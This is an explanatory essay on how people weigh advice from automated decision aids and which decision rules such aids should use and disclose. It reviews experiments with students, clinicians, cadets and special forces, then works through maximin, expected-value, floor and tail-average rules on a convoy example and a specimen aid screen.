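If people cannot tell when an aid is wrong, more information about its reasoning might help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students who managed uninhabited vehicles in a simulation. In each of 200 missions, two vehicles could search an area, and the student had to pick the better one by comparing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Weather and other conditions changed these figures. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time.

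In half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores and which conditions it had included. A student could notice, for example, that the aid had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route. With this display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations and decided faster. They did not reject more of the incorrect ones, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to agree.

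About half the students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, either "highly confident" (90 per cent) or "somewhat confident" (60 per cent). These students accepted more advice, both good and bad, when the aid was highly confident, and less of both when it was only somewhat confident. Overall, they were no better at telling good advice from bad than students who never saw the ratings. Bartlett and McCarley had found much the same when their aid showed the strength of its evidence.

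How bad each kind of mistake is may help explain why the confidence rating brought no benefit. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, a student with no other information should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong, even at 60 per cent confidence. The rating could have changed the best answer only for students who had formed their own view.

With a small change, the experiment could have tested the worst-case view. If wrongly accepting Plan A were three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an expected-value operator with no other evidence would accept advice only above 75 per cent confidence. This operator would accept the "highly confident" recommendations and reject the others, while a maximin operator would reject them all. The students' response to the ratings is some evidence that they took probabilities into account, but in the actual task a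 strict worst-case planner had no reason to prefer either plan.

### Higher stakes and hidden costs

Recent experiments have tested whether people who receive AI advice become more careful when they have more to lose. These experiments raised the overall stakes rather than making one kind of mistake worse than the other. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), online workers looked for fake reviews with an AI's help. The researchers relied on people's dislike of losing money to put some workers under pressure, and those workers used the advice more appropriately.

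*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people the option of suspending judgement instead of answering. When money depended on their answers, participants asked for AI advice much less often and were somewhat more likely to suspend judgement. Those who had advice also became more accurate, because they overrode it more often. But the advice sharply reduced the number of people who suspended judgement, whether or not money was at stake.

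Suspending judgement resembles shutting down the plant, since it avoids the risk of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a strict worst-case planner suspends judgement whatever the AI recommends. The participants were more willing to answer once they had advice, which suggests that most of them weren't following this rule. They may have trusted the AI too much, but they were treating its advice as evidence.

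Clinicians reacted to an AI's silence in a way that also does not suggest worst-case planning. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions alone, with AI advice, or with an AI that could withhold its advice:

| | Alone | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Needless treatment | 40% | 55% |
| Failure to treat a patient who needed it | 31% | 41% |

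When the AI could withhold advice, the rate of needless treatment returned to about its original level, but failures to treat remained significantly more common than among clinicians working alone. If leaving a sick patient untreated is the worst outcome, a clinician who plans for the worst should treat when the AI gives no advice. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. Failures to treat increased among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it.

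People also consider factors that an experimenter or employer may not have accounted for, such as effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or make the effort to solve the problem independently. If saving that effort matters enough, a person who maximises expected utility accepts the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate. An operator who accepts doubtful advice at the end of a long shift could be doing so to save effort, without trusting the aid very much.

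Concern for reputation can lead operators to override a recommendation that is more likely to be right than their own answer. In the model from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right. A worker who also cares about reputation, and whose supervisors look down on people who rely on AI, switches only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the reputational penalty. For example, if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and the penalty is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 75 per cent sure of a different answer keeps it, because switching would add only 5 points.

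An operator at the plant might expect heavy blame for missing a fault after accepting the aid's report. If the blame matters as much to the operator as the damage, a missed fault counts as a loss of 200, and accepting the report carries an average loss of 6. The operator then shuts the plant down because doing so has a lower average loss. This would look overly cautious to the plant's owner, who counts only the damage of 100.

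### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Most of these experiments used students and online workers, and military operators' training could lead them to treat advice differently. The reserve naval officers who overrode the OPINT aid mostly chose a lower alert than it recommended, which seems inconsistent with worst-case planning. But that test had no civilian comparison group.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants had ten seconds or less to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers, they received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested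 or still in testing.

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Wrong advice from the algorithm misled the public in 9.0 per cent of all the easier rounds, including those with correct advice, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates for rounds with wrong advice only at 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

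How thoroughly the adviser had been tested also mattered more to cadets than to the public. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. A cadet who ignored probabilities would have had no reason to make this distinction. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to either group, so the cadets' reluctance to change their answers did not come from a particular distrust of machines. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports another experiment, in which people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it just as often.

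Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups were about equally likely to reject correct advice from the algorithm, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This result is less secure. They describe the analysis as covering only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer, but it includes 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the totals for all easier rounds with algorithmic advice (roughly 520 and 1,580). Many of the supposed rejections may therefore come from people whose first answer already matched the correct advice.

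The finding that cadets were misled less often is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They matched the groups on age (about 22) and university education, but other differences remained. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets all attended one American academy and had volunteered in return for course credit, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. They were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public. People who are good at identifying aircraft have less reason to change their answers, although the statistical adjustment should remove some of this effect. Cadets are not yet officers, and experienced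 officers might respond differently.

### Special operations members choosing a route

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, compared students with much more experienced military personnel. The researchers asked 126 American students to choose the safest of three convoy routes through a hostile city. A computer map showed enemy territory and the sites of earlier roadside bombs, and one route clearly had less of both. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information, and nobody recommended the third.

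The students followed the officer slightly more often than the map, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, and those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. Neither perception reliably predicted which route they took. This gap between trust and action matters for studies of what shapes trust in AI within the US military, such as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), because officers who report little trust in an aid may still follow it.

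*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on the same task. A significantly higher proportion of the military group took the route that nobody had recommended. The students chose the map's route and the officer's route somewhat more often, but these differences could be due to chance. The military group also rated the situation as less risky than the students did (3.14 versus 4.52) and found the task less demanding.

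Fear of the worst outcome does not obviously explain why participants took the third route, overriding both sources of advice, because the group that did so more often saw less danger. Experienced soldiers may have trusted their own reading of the map, or expected the enemy to watch the more attractive routes. The danger ratings are weak evidence either way, because participants gave them after choosing, and confidence in their chosen route may have made them feel safer.

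The comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference. The special operations members were 38 on average and the students 19, so the members also had almost two decades more experience of every kind. The difference only just met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, and it could have fallen short if a few of the 29 people in the military group had chosen differently. The members had also chosen and qualified for an unusual kind of military work, so other soldiers might behave more like the students.

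Neither the aircraft study nor the convoy study tests maximin against expected value. The aircraft study did not specify how bad each mistake would be, and the convoy task asked for the safest route without stating what could happen on each one. The cautious choice depends on these consequences. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Firing was the maximin choice if the crew thought the worst outcome was an attack on their ship, but holding fire was the maximin choice if they thought it was the death of everyone on an airliner.

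The aircraft task could distinguish worst-case from expected-outcome reasoning if participants lost 100 points for firing on a friendly aircraft and 5 for letting a hostile one pass. Without other evidence, an operator who maximised the expected score would accept advice that an aircraft was hostile if that advice was wrong less than about 5 per cent of the time. An operator who minimised the worst possible loss (maximin) would hold fire however accurate the advice was. Giving the same task to officers and to civilians of the same age would show whether the two groups differ in how they weigh the losses or only in how much they trust the advice.

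## Which rule a decision aid should use and what it should show

An operator who holds fire no matter how accurate the advice is may be applying maximin correctly. The designer of the aid has to decide whether to correct this reasoning, copy it or allow for it, and the choice depends partly on whether the reasoning is an error.

### Whether worst-case reasoning is an error

The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin in 1975 because it lets an unlikely disaster determine the whole decision. In his example, someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better job in Chicago but would have to fly there, and the plane could crash. Because death is worse than a tedious job, under maximin this person should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

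Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls, the philosopher who built a theory of justice on maximin. Rawls recommended the rule only under three conditions: the person has hardly any basis for estimating probabilities, cares little for anything above what the maximin option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. A convoy decision can meet the last two. If the base needs only 15 trucks, then the mountain road guarantees enough, more trucks would add little, and the eight that might arrive by the coast would be too few. But the first condition fails once the staff have useful intelligence about the enemy.

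Harsanyi's objection applies much less to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. If the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million, anyone who would ever fly for work should accept the job at every probability in that range, so the rule recommends accepting it. The rule leads to a more cautious choice only when the range is wide enough to change the answer.

The argument for such caution is that a single probability may imply more knowledge than anyone has. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions the evidence cannot support. He writes about public policy, such as medical treatment and climate change. He argues that when a planner cannot credibly settle on one set of probabilities and no option dominates, no choice can be called optimal.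 The planner can only use a reasonable rule, such as maximin or minimax regret.

These two rules can recommend different roads. Suppose again that the chance of a heavy enemy presence is between 5 and 35 per cent:

| Chance of a heavy presence | Average loss, coast | Average loss, mountain | Regret if the staff chose the coast | Regret if they chose the mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.97 | 4.05 | 0 | 2.08 |
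| 35% | 5.14 | 4.35 | 0.79 | 0 |

Maxmin expected utility still selects the mountain. Minimax regret, applied to the same averages, selects the coast, because the coast is at most 0.79 trucks worse than the better road. Manski also shows that a planner can reduce the largest regret by dividing a population between two treatments. Here, the staff would send about 14 of every 50 convoys over the mountain, which keeps the regret below 0.6 trucks per convoy at either end of the range. They could do better still by learning from the first few convoys.

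The case for using averages is stronger when the decision is repeated. Over 50 convoys, with the original 10 per cent chance of a heavy presence, the coastal road loses 125 trucks on average and the mountain road 205. If the enemy's strength on each trip is independent of the others, there is less than one chance in 2,000 that the coastal road would lose more trucks overall. About five coastal convoys would lose 12 trucks each, but the trucks saved on the other 45 would more than make up for those losses.

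The argument weakens if one cause affects every trip. If the enemy's strength stays the same all season, the averages are still 125 and 205, but the coast road has a 10 per cent chance of losing 600 trucks, compared with 250 on the mountain road. Staff who switched roads after the first bad trip would avoid most of that loss.

Averages are also a poor guide when the first disaster ends the series. If losing 12 trucks at once would force the base to surrender, the chance of getting 50 convoys along the coast without a surrender is about 0.5 per cent. This is a good reason to take the mountain, but the probabilities still matter. Maximising expected utility also favours the mountain if surrender is rated bad enough, and favours the coast again if a heavy presence becomes unlikely enough.

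A designer therefore has good reason to correct an operator who refuses the coast when the chance of a heavy presence is one in a million, but little reason to do so when the chance is somewhere between 5 and 35 per cent. Caution is also justified when an enemy can learn the route, as in the ambush game, even if past frequencies are well known.

### Copying the operator's rule or recommending the best average

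One design matches the aid to its operator. The designer estimates the operator's pessimism weight from past choices, and the aid applies that weight to new plans. The best argument for this design is that the operator is responsible for the result, so the operator's attitude to losses should count, not the programmer's. This design should also lead to few overrides.

An aid that infers its rule from an operator's past choices typically fails by copying a mistaken belief, or the designer's misreading of one. Suppose an operator took the mountain road several times last month because local reports put the chance of a heavy enemy presence on the coast at 30 per cent, not the aid's 10. These choices could also fit Hurwicz's rule with a pessimism weight of 0.4, so software that records only the chosen roads could adopt that rule. The enemy then withdraws and the chance falls to 1 per cent. The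 operator, who goes by averages, now wants the coast road, but the aid still recommends the mountain because Hurwicz's rule ignores probabilities.

Even an aid that perfectly copies how operators decide may be of little use. Waldenström and colleagues note that what people do is not necessarily a good guide to what they should do. They also expect people to ignore support for the parts of a task they already find easy, so an aid that points out the worst outcome may not help an operator who can spot it at a glance.

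The second design recommends the option with the best expected value and explains that option's worst case. The best argument for it is that this rule tends to give the best average result over many repeated decisions. Anyone with the table can also check the sum. Waldenström and colleagues add that starting from the mean places a commander's forces near the "centre of gravity" of the threat instead of committing them to one extreme.

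Basing advice on the average loss and printing the worst case beside it fails when losing many trucks at once is worse than losing the same number over several trips. The average treats 12 trucks lost on one trip the same as one truck lost on each of 12 trips, and the operator has to correct for this. Some operators will override the aid whenever they see the warning, losing an average of 1.6 more trucks per convoy, and others will ignore the warning. In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, explanations mainly made students more willing to agree with the aid.

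If the organisation can say how much worse a large loss is than a small one, the aid can base its recommendations on expected utility instead. Commanders may find it easier to name a loss they will not risk than to say whether harm grows with the square or the cube of the number of trucks lost.

### Setting a floor

A floor rule uses that limit directly. Waldenström and colleagues call the limit a security level, and it consists of two numbers: the lowest outcome that the commander will tolerate, and the highest acceptable probability of falling below it. For the convoy it has the form

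P(loss of more than L trucks) ≤ q

where L is the largest tolerable loss and q is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

If L is 10 trucks, a q of 5 per cent excludes the coast, while a q of 15 per cent allows it to be chosen for its average outcome, as in the earlier example of two-stage choice. The probabilities of all outcomes worse than L are added together. If mines, an air attack and a landslide each had a separate 2 per cent chance of destroying more than ten trucks, each risk alone would be within a q of 5 per cent, but the road would be excluded because they total 6 per cent.

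The best argument for a floor is that it lets probabilities matter while still ruling out some gambles. Unlike a maximin aid, an aid with a floor would release the convoy to the coast if the chance of a heavy presence fell to one in a thousand.

The rule's typical failure comes from its sharp cutoff, because it checks how often losses exceed the permitted number of trucks but not by how much. A road that lost 11 trucks on six trips in 100 and none on the other 94 would break the 5 per cent limit, although its average loss is only 0.66 trucks. A road with a 4 per cent chance of losing all 20 trucks would pass.

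A tail average corrects for this by averaging the losses over a fixed share of cases, counted from the worst. Financial analysts call it expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. In the worst fifth of coastal convoys, half meet a heavy presence and lose 12 trucks and half meet a medium one and lose 3, for an average of 7.5. On the mountain, the losses are 5 and 4, for an average of 4.5. A limit of six trucks on this average would exclude the coast, and unlike the security level, the average would rise if the heaviest coastal loss rose from 12 to 18.

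The size of the tail is again a choice. If the tail covers every case, the result is the ordinary average, which favours the coast. If it covers only the worst tenth, the comparison is 12 for the coast against 5 for the mountain, as in maximin. The mountain has the lower tail average whenever the tail covers less than about 47 per cent of cases.

Designers also have to say what period the limit covers. If each convoy carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, a season of 50 convoys carries a 92 per cent chance of at least one. To keep the risk for the whole season at 5 per cent, the limit for each convoy would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

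The probabilities may be vague as well. If the chance of a heavy presence is between 5 and 35 per cent, the coast meets a 15 per cent limit at the bottom of the range and exceeds it at the top. An aid that requires an option to meet the limit at every plausible probability is applying it in a worst-case way, and its designer should say so.

Setting a floor on outcomes can increase total losses. Over 1,000 convoys, always taking the mountain route avoids about 100 losses of 12 trucks but loses about 1,600 more trucks in total, or a net 16 more for each large loss avoided. That trade makes sense only if losing 12 trucks at once does much more harm than losing them a few at a time.

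### Showing several criteria

The fourth design shows how each option does on several criteria and lets the operator choose, rather than applying a single rule. The best argument for this design is that if Manski is right that no rule is optimal when the probabilities are in doubt, an aid that gives one answer hides a judgement that somebody has made.

In *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, a 2003 RAND collection, Kulick and Davis apply the same idea to military planning. They object to rating a plan only by how it fares against the enemy's most damaging reply, because doing so steers commanders towards minimax. They propose showing a likely, a best and a worst outcome for every plan, then looking for ways to make the best more probable and the worst less so.

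An example by Davis compares a deliberate attack with fast, deep thrusts towards a city. The deliberate attack rates as "marginal" throughout. The ratings for the thrusts depend on what the staff believe about the enemy:

| Staff's view | Likely outcome | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy may defend skilfully | Marginal | Very good | Very bad | Bad |
| The enemy lacks the training to do so | Marginal | Very good | Bad | Marginal |
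| Air power would also stop enemy manoeuvres | Marginal | Very good | Marginal | Good |

A commander who sees only the first "very bad" will reject the thrusts, while one who sees the whole row may accept them for the chance of a quick collapse. Davis acknowledges that accepting them could be unwise. The ratings are illustrative and no commanders used the display in a test, so the example shows how a layout could affect a decision but not how often it does.

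The overall column also shows how an aid can apply a rule without telling the operator. Davis explains that the column weights the three outcomes equally, but on an evenly spaced scale that would make the first row "marginal", since "very good" and "very bad" cancel out. The printed "bad" implies either an uneven scale or extra weight on the worst outcome, and an operator would need to know which.

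Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, have built displays of this kind for emergency services. A computer runs hundreds or thousands of "what if" cases for each option, varying conditions such as traffic and the size of a fire, and plots the cost of every case. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury et al., 2013) gives an example with three options that have the same average cost, so an aid that compared only averages could not choose between them. The second option has the lowest worst-case cost. The first has the highest worst-case cost but also the lowest best-case cost, and would suit a manager who could prevent the event that causes the high cost.

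These displays are meant to give people what the researchers call option awareness, an understanding of how the options compare and why. The researchers hope this will lead people to robust options, which give acceptable results over the widest range of plausible conditions. Looking for robust options is close to using a floor rule, because somebody has to set the standard for an acceptable result, and the display then shows how many cases meet it.

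The count is a fair guide only if the computer runs each condition about as often as it is likely to occur. In the convoy example, an analyst who ran the light, medium and heavy cases equally often would plot coastal losses averaging 5.3 trucks and mountain losses averaging 4.3. The mountain would look better on average, although the staff's probabilities favour the coast, and an operator could not detect the discrepancy from the plot.

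An experiment by the MITRE team and Indiana University gives some evidence that such displays help. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) describes one of four studies, in which people decided how many police cars or fire engines to send to 40 simulated emergencies. One group saw only a description of each emergency, while the other also saw how each number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes. People with the display sent the correct number 67 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those without it, mostly because those without it sent too few. People with the display were also much more confident. Both groups took about the same time to decide, although Drury and colleagues describe the team's research as showing faster decisions too.

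Participants chose between options rather than judging a recommendation. The article also leaves out how the researchers defined the correct number. If it was the number with the lowest average cost in the simulation, the display nearly gave participants the answer, and the result would show only that people can read the display, not that they choose well by their own standard.

Ward's review in *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority* finds that more information and more choice make people surer of their decisions but can make the decisions worse, especially when the task is hard or complex. Familiarity reduces the harm. An operator comparing five plans on four criteria has 20 figures to consider, perhaps in a minute.

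This design typically fails when the operator picks the criterion after seeing which plan it favours. The operator can then cite the average to justify the coast or the worst case to justify the mountain, whichever they already preferred. Kulick and Davis warn of a similar problem with databases, where users search for support for what they already think. One remedy is to settle the criteria first. *Supporting AI-Augmented* (2025) describes a prototype called InDecision, in which an AI tool helps people work out and revise their criteria for decisions such as hiring and school admissions. A military staff could work out its criteria in the same way before the aid shows how any route scores.

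### A specimen screen for the convoy

A floor rule and a short list of other criteria can share a screen. The aid gives one recommendation, so the operator has an answer when time is short, and the other figures show what the answer costs. For the original convoy, with a limit of 5 per cent, the screen might read:

| Item | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Advice | Take the mountain road. |
| Rule | Exclude any road with more than a 5% chance of losing over 10 trucks. Of the rest, take the road with the lowest average loss. The brigade commander set this limit. |
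| Expected loss | Mountain 4.1 trucks, coast 2.5 trucks. |
| Worst plausible loss | Mountain 5 trucks, coast 12 trucks. Each has a 10% chance (10 convoys in 100). |
| Average loss in the worst fifth of cases | Mountain 4.5 trucks, coast 7.5 trucks. |
| Cost of the limit | 1.6 more trucks lost per convoy, on average. |
| Source of the probabilities | Staff judgement, not a count of past convoys. The chance of a heavy presence could be 5% to 35%. |
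| What would change the advice to the coast | The chance of a heavy presence falls to 5% or less, or the coastal loss in that case falls to 10 trucks or fewer, or the commander raises the limit to at least 10%. |

An operator who has just heard that the enemy is leaving can use the last row to see that this report bears on the advice, and roughly how far the probability would have to fall to change it. An operator who only distrusts the estimate can see that raising it would not strengthen the case for the coast.

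In *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, Drury, Klein and colleagues outline how software could find such conditions when there are too many cases to inspect by hand. An expert first sets the cost that separates good outcomes from bad. A program then sorts the simulated cases by the conditions that best predict whether the outcome is good or bad. In their example, sending two fire engines or fewer always ended badly. For a small fire, sending more than three from one particular station always ended well if they arrived within seven minutes, so the user would know to check the traffic. They presented mock-ups and a prototype but no results from users.

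Waldenström and colleagues suggest another check for cases where the probabilities are ranges. The software narrows every range step by step towards its best estimate and notes when one option becomes better at every remaining figure. In the convoy example without a floor, the range is 5 to 35 per cent and the best estimate is 10. Once the range has narrowed by about a third, to between 7 and 27 per cent, the coast has the lower average loss at every remaining figure. The screen could therefore show that the advice based on averages holds unless the true probability is above about 27 per cent.

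The screen gives the chance both as a percentage and as a number of convoys because people often misread percentages. Kulick and Davis describe a problem given to experienced health professionals. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Nearly half thought that someone who tested positive had a 95 per cent chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2 per cent, since some 50 healthy people test positive for each sick one. In a later version, people who received the same facts as numbers of people did much better.

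Other researchers dispute the explanation. Kulick and Davis point out that a count such as "two times out of ten" can sound like a record of past events when it is only somebody's opinion, so the screen shows where its probabilities come from.

Leaving the figures out would probably be worse. In *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, people decided whether to close a school because of the weather. Numerical probabilities helped them both when they had two options and when they could also delay opening. Adding the option to delay shifted their mistakes from taking too much risk to taking too little. A convoy screen that offered "wait a day" might therefore make operators more cautious even if the figures stayed the same.

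The "worst plausible loss" an aid shows can only come from the outcomes on its list, and Manski notes that decision theory does not deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of. If a landslide could trap the whole convoy on the mountain and the designers left it out, a displayed worst loss of 5 trucks would be falsely reassuring.

### What aids disclose about their rules

Many aids for emergency services have had no decision rule to disclose, so users applied their own. Drury and colleagues found that most described the situation, such as where a fire was and which vehicles were free, and left users to compare the options. One system, ARGOS, predicted the consequences of chemical and nuclear incidents, and another tool listed the costs of different ways to fight a fire.

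An assistant built on a language model can introduce a decision rule less visibly. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) presents SERA, which comments while people gather information about their options. It gives either detailed comparisons or a brief summary of what matters most at that point. For the convoy, a brief summary could be "you usually lose fewer trucks on the coast" or "you could lose 12 trucks on the coast". Both are true, but the first favours the expected-outcome rule and the second favours the worst-case rule.

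Asking an assistant built on a language model which rule it uses may not produce a reliable answer. Unless the designers have added a separate calculation, the model has no line of code that ranks the roads, and its explanation may not match the process that produced the advice. SERA, InDecision and the MITRE displays are research tools, so they are poor evidence of how openly the makers of current military or hospital products state their rules. A buyer can test a product to find out which rule its advice follows.

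The four pairs of roads that distinguish six rules in human operators could also test which rule an aid follows. An aid that recommends the mountain road in the first pair and the coast road in the other three behaves as if it follows a floor rule with a 5 per cent limit. The tester should repeat each question with the roads in the opposite order, and with the number of trucks arriving instead of the number lost. If the advice changes, the aid isn't following a stable rule that could be disclosed.

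### Who sets the floor, and how to test the design

Manski divides the work between society, which decides what counts as a good outcome, and researchers, who establish what might happen. A military organisation could divide it the same way. Intelligence staff would supply the probabilities. The commander responsible for both the trucks and the base would set the limit, after seeing that it gives up 16 trucks for each large loss avoided. Programmers would do neither, although they often do both when nobody else supplies the numbers. In a hospital, clinicians and, where possible, the patients who bear the risk would need to agree to the equivalent limit.

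The commander should set the limit before seeing the routes. Moving it from 5 to 15 per cent reverses the advice, so anyone who can change it afterwards can make the aid recommend the route they prefer. Operators may still need to depart from the limit in an emergency, and the aid should record when they do. If no route meets the limit, the aid should refer the decision to a higher level, as the old naval manual required of commanders, rather than relax the limit without notice until one does.

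Testing can begin without operators. The designers run the aid on invented cases with known answers and check that it never recommends a dominated option. They then change each input slightly. If the chance of a heavy presence moves from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent, this floor rule sends the convoy to the other road, so the designers should find out how often real estimates fall that close to the limit.

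A trial with operators should compare the designs on the same cases, including several on which the rules disagree. It should score choices against a standard that doesn't come from any of the competing aids, unlike the strike timing test, which scored people against the aid's own total. The organisation could provide this standard by stating in advance how bad each loss would be. Researchers should then score each choice by its prospects at the time, not its outcome, because a good choice can end badly. If each person made one decision, they would need about 60 people per design to detect a difference as large as 67 versus 42 per cent correct.

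Some of the cases should contain errors. If the aid receives a false report of a light enemy presence while the operator has better information, a good screen should lead the operator to override the aid. In others, the aid should be right but give advice that looks alarming. Researchers can count useful and harmful overrides separately. They can also ask operators afterwards what rule the aid used and what would have changed its advice, because operators who cannot answer have not understood the screen, even if they followed it.

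Before anyone relies on the aid, it can run alongside normal planning with its advice hidden from the staff. A few months of this would show how often the aid and the staff choose differently, and whether the estimated probabilities match what the convoys meet. Rare losses are harder to check. If a heavy presence occurs on one trip in ten, 20 convoys still have about a 12 per cent chance of never meeting one.
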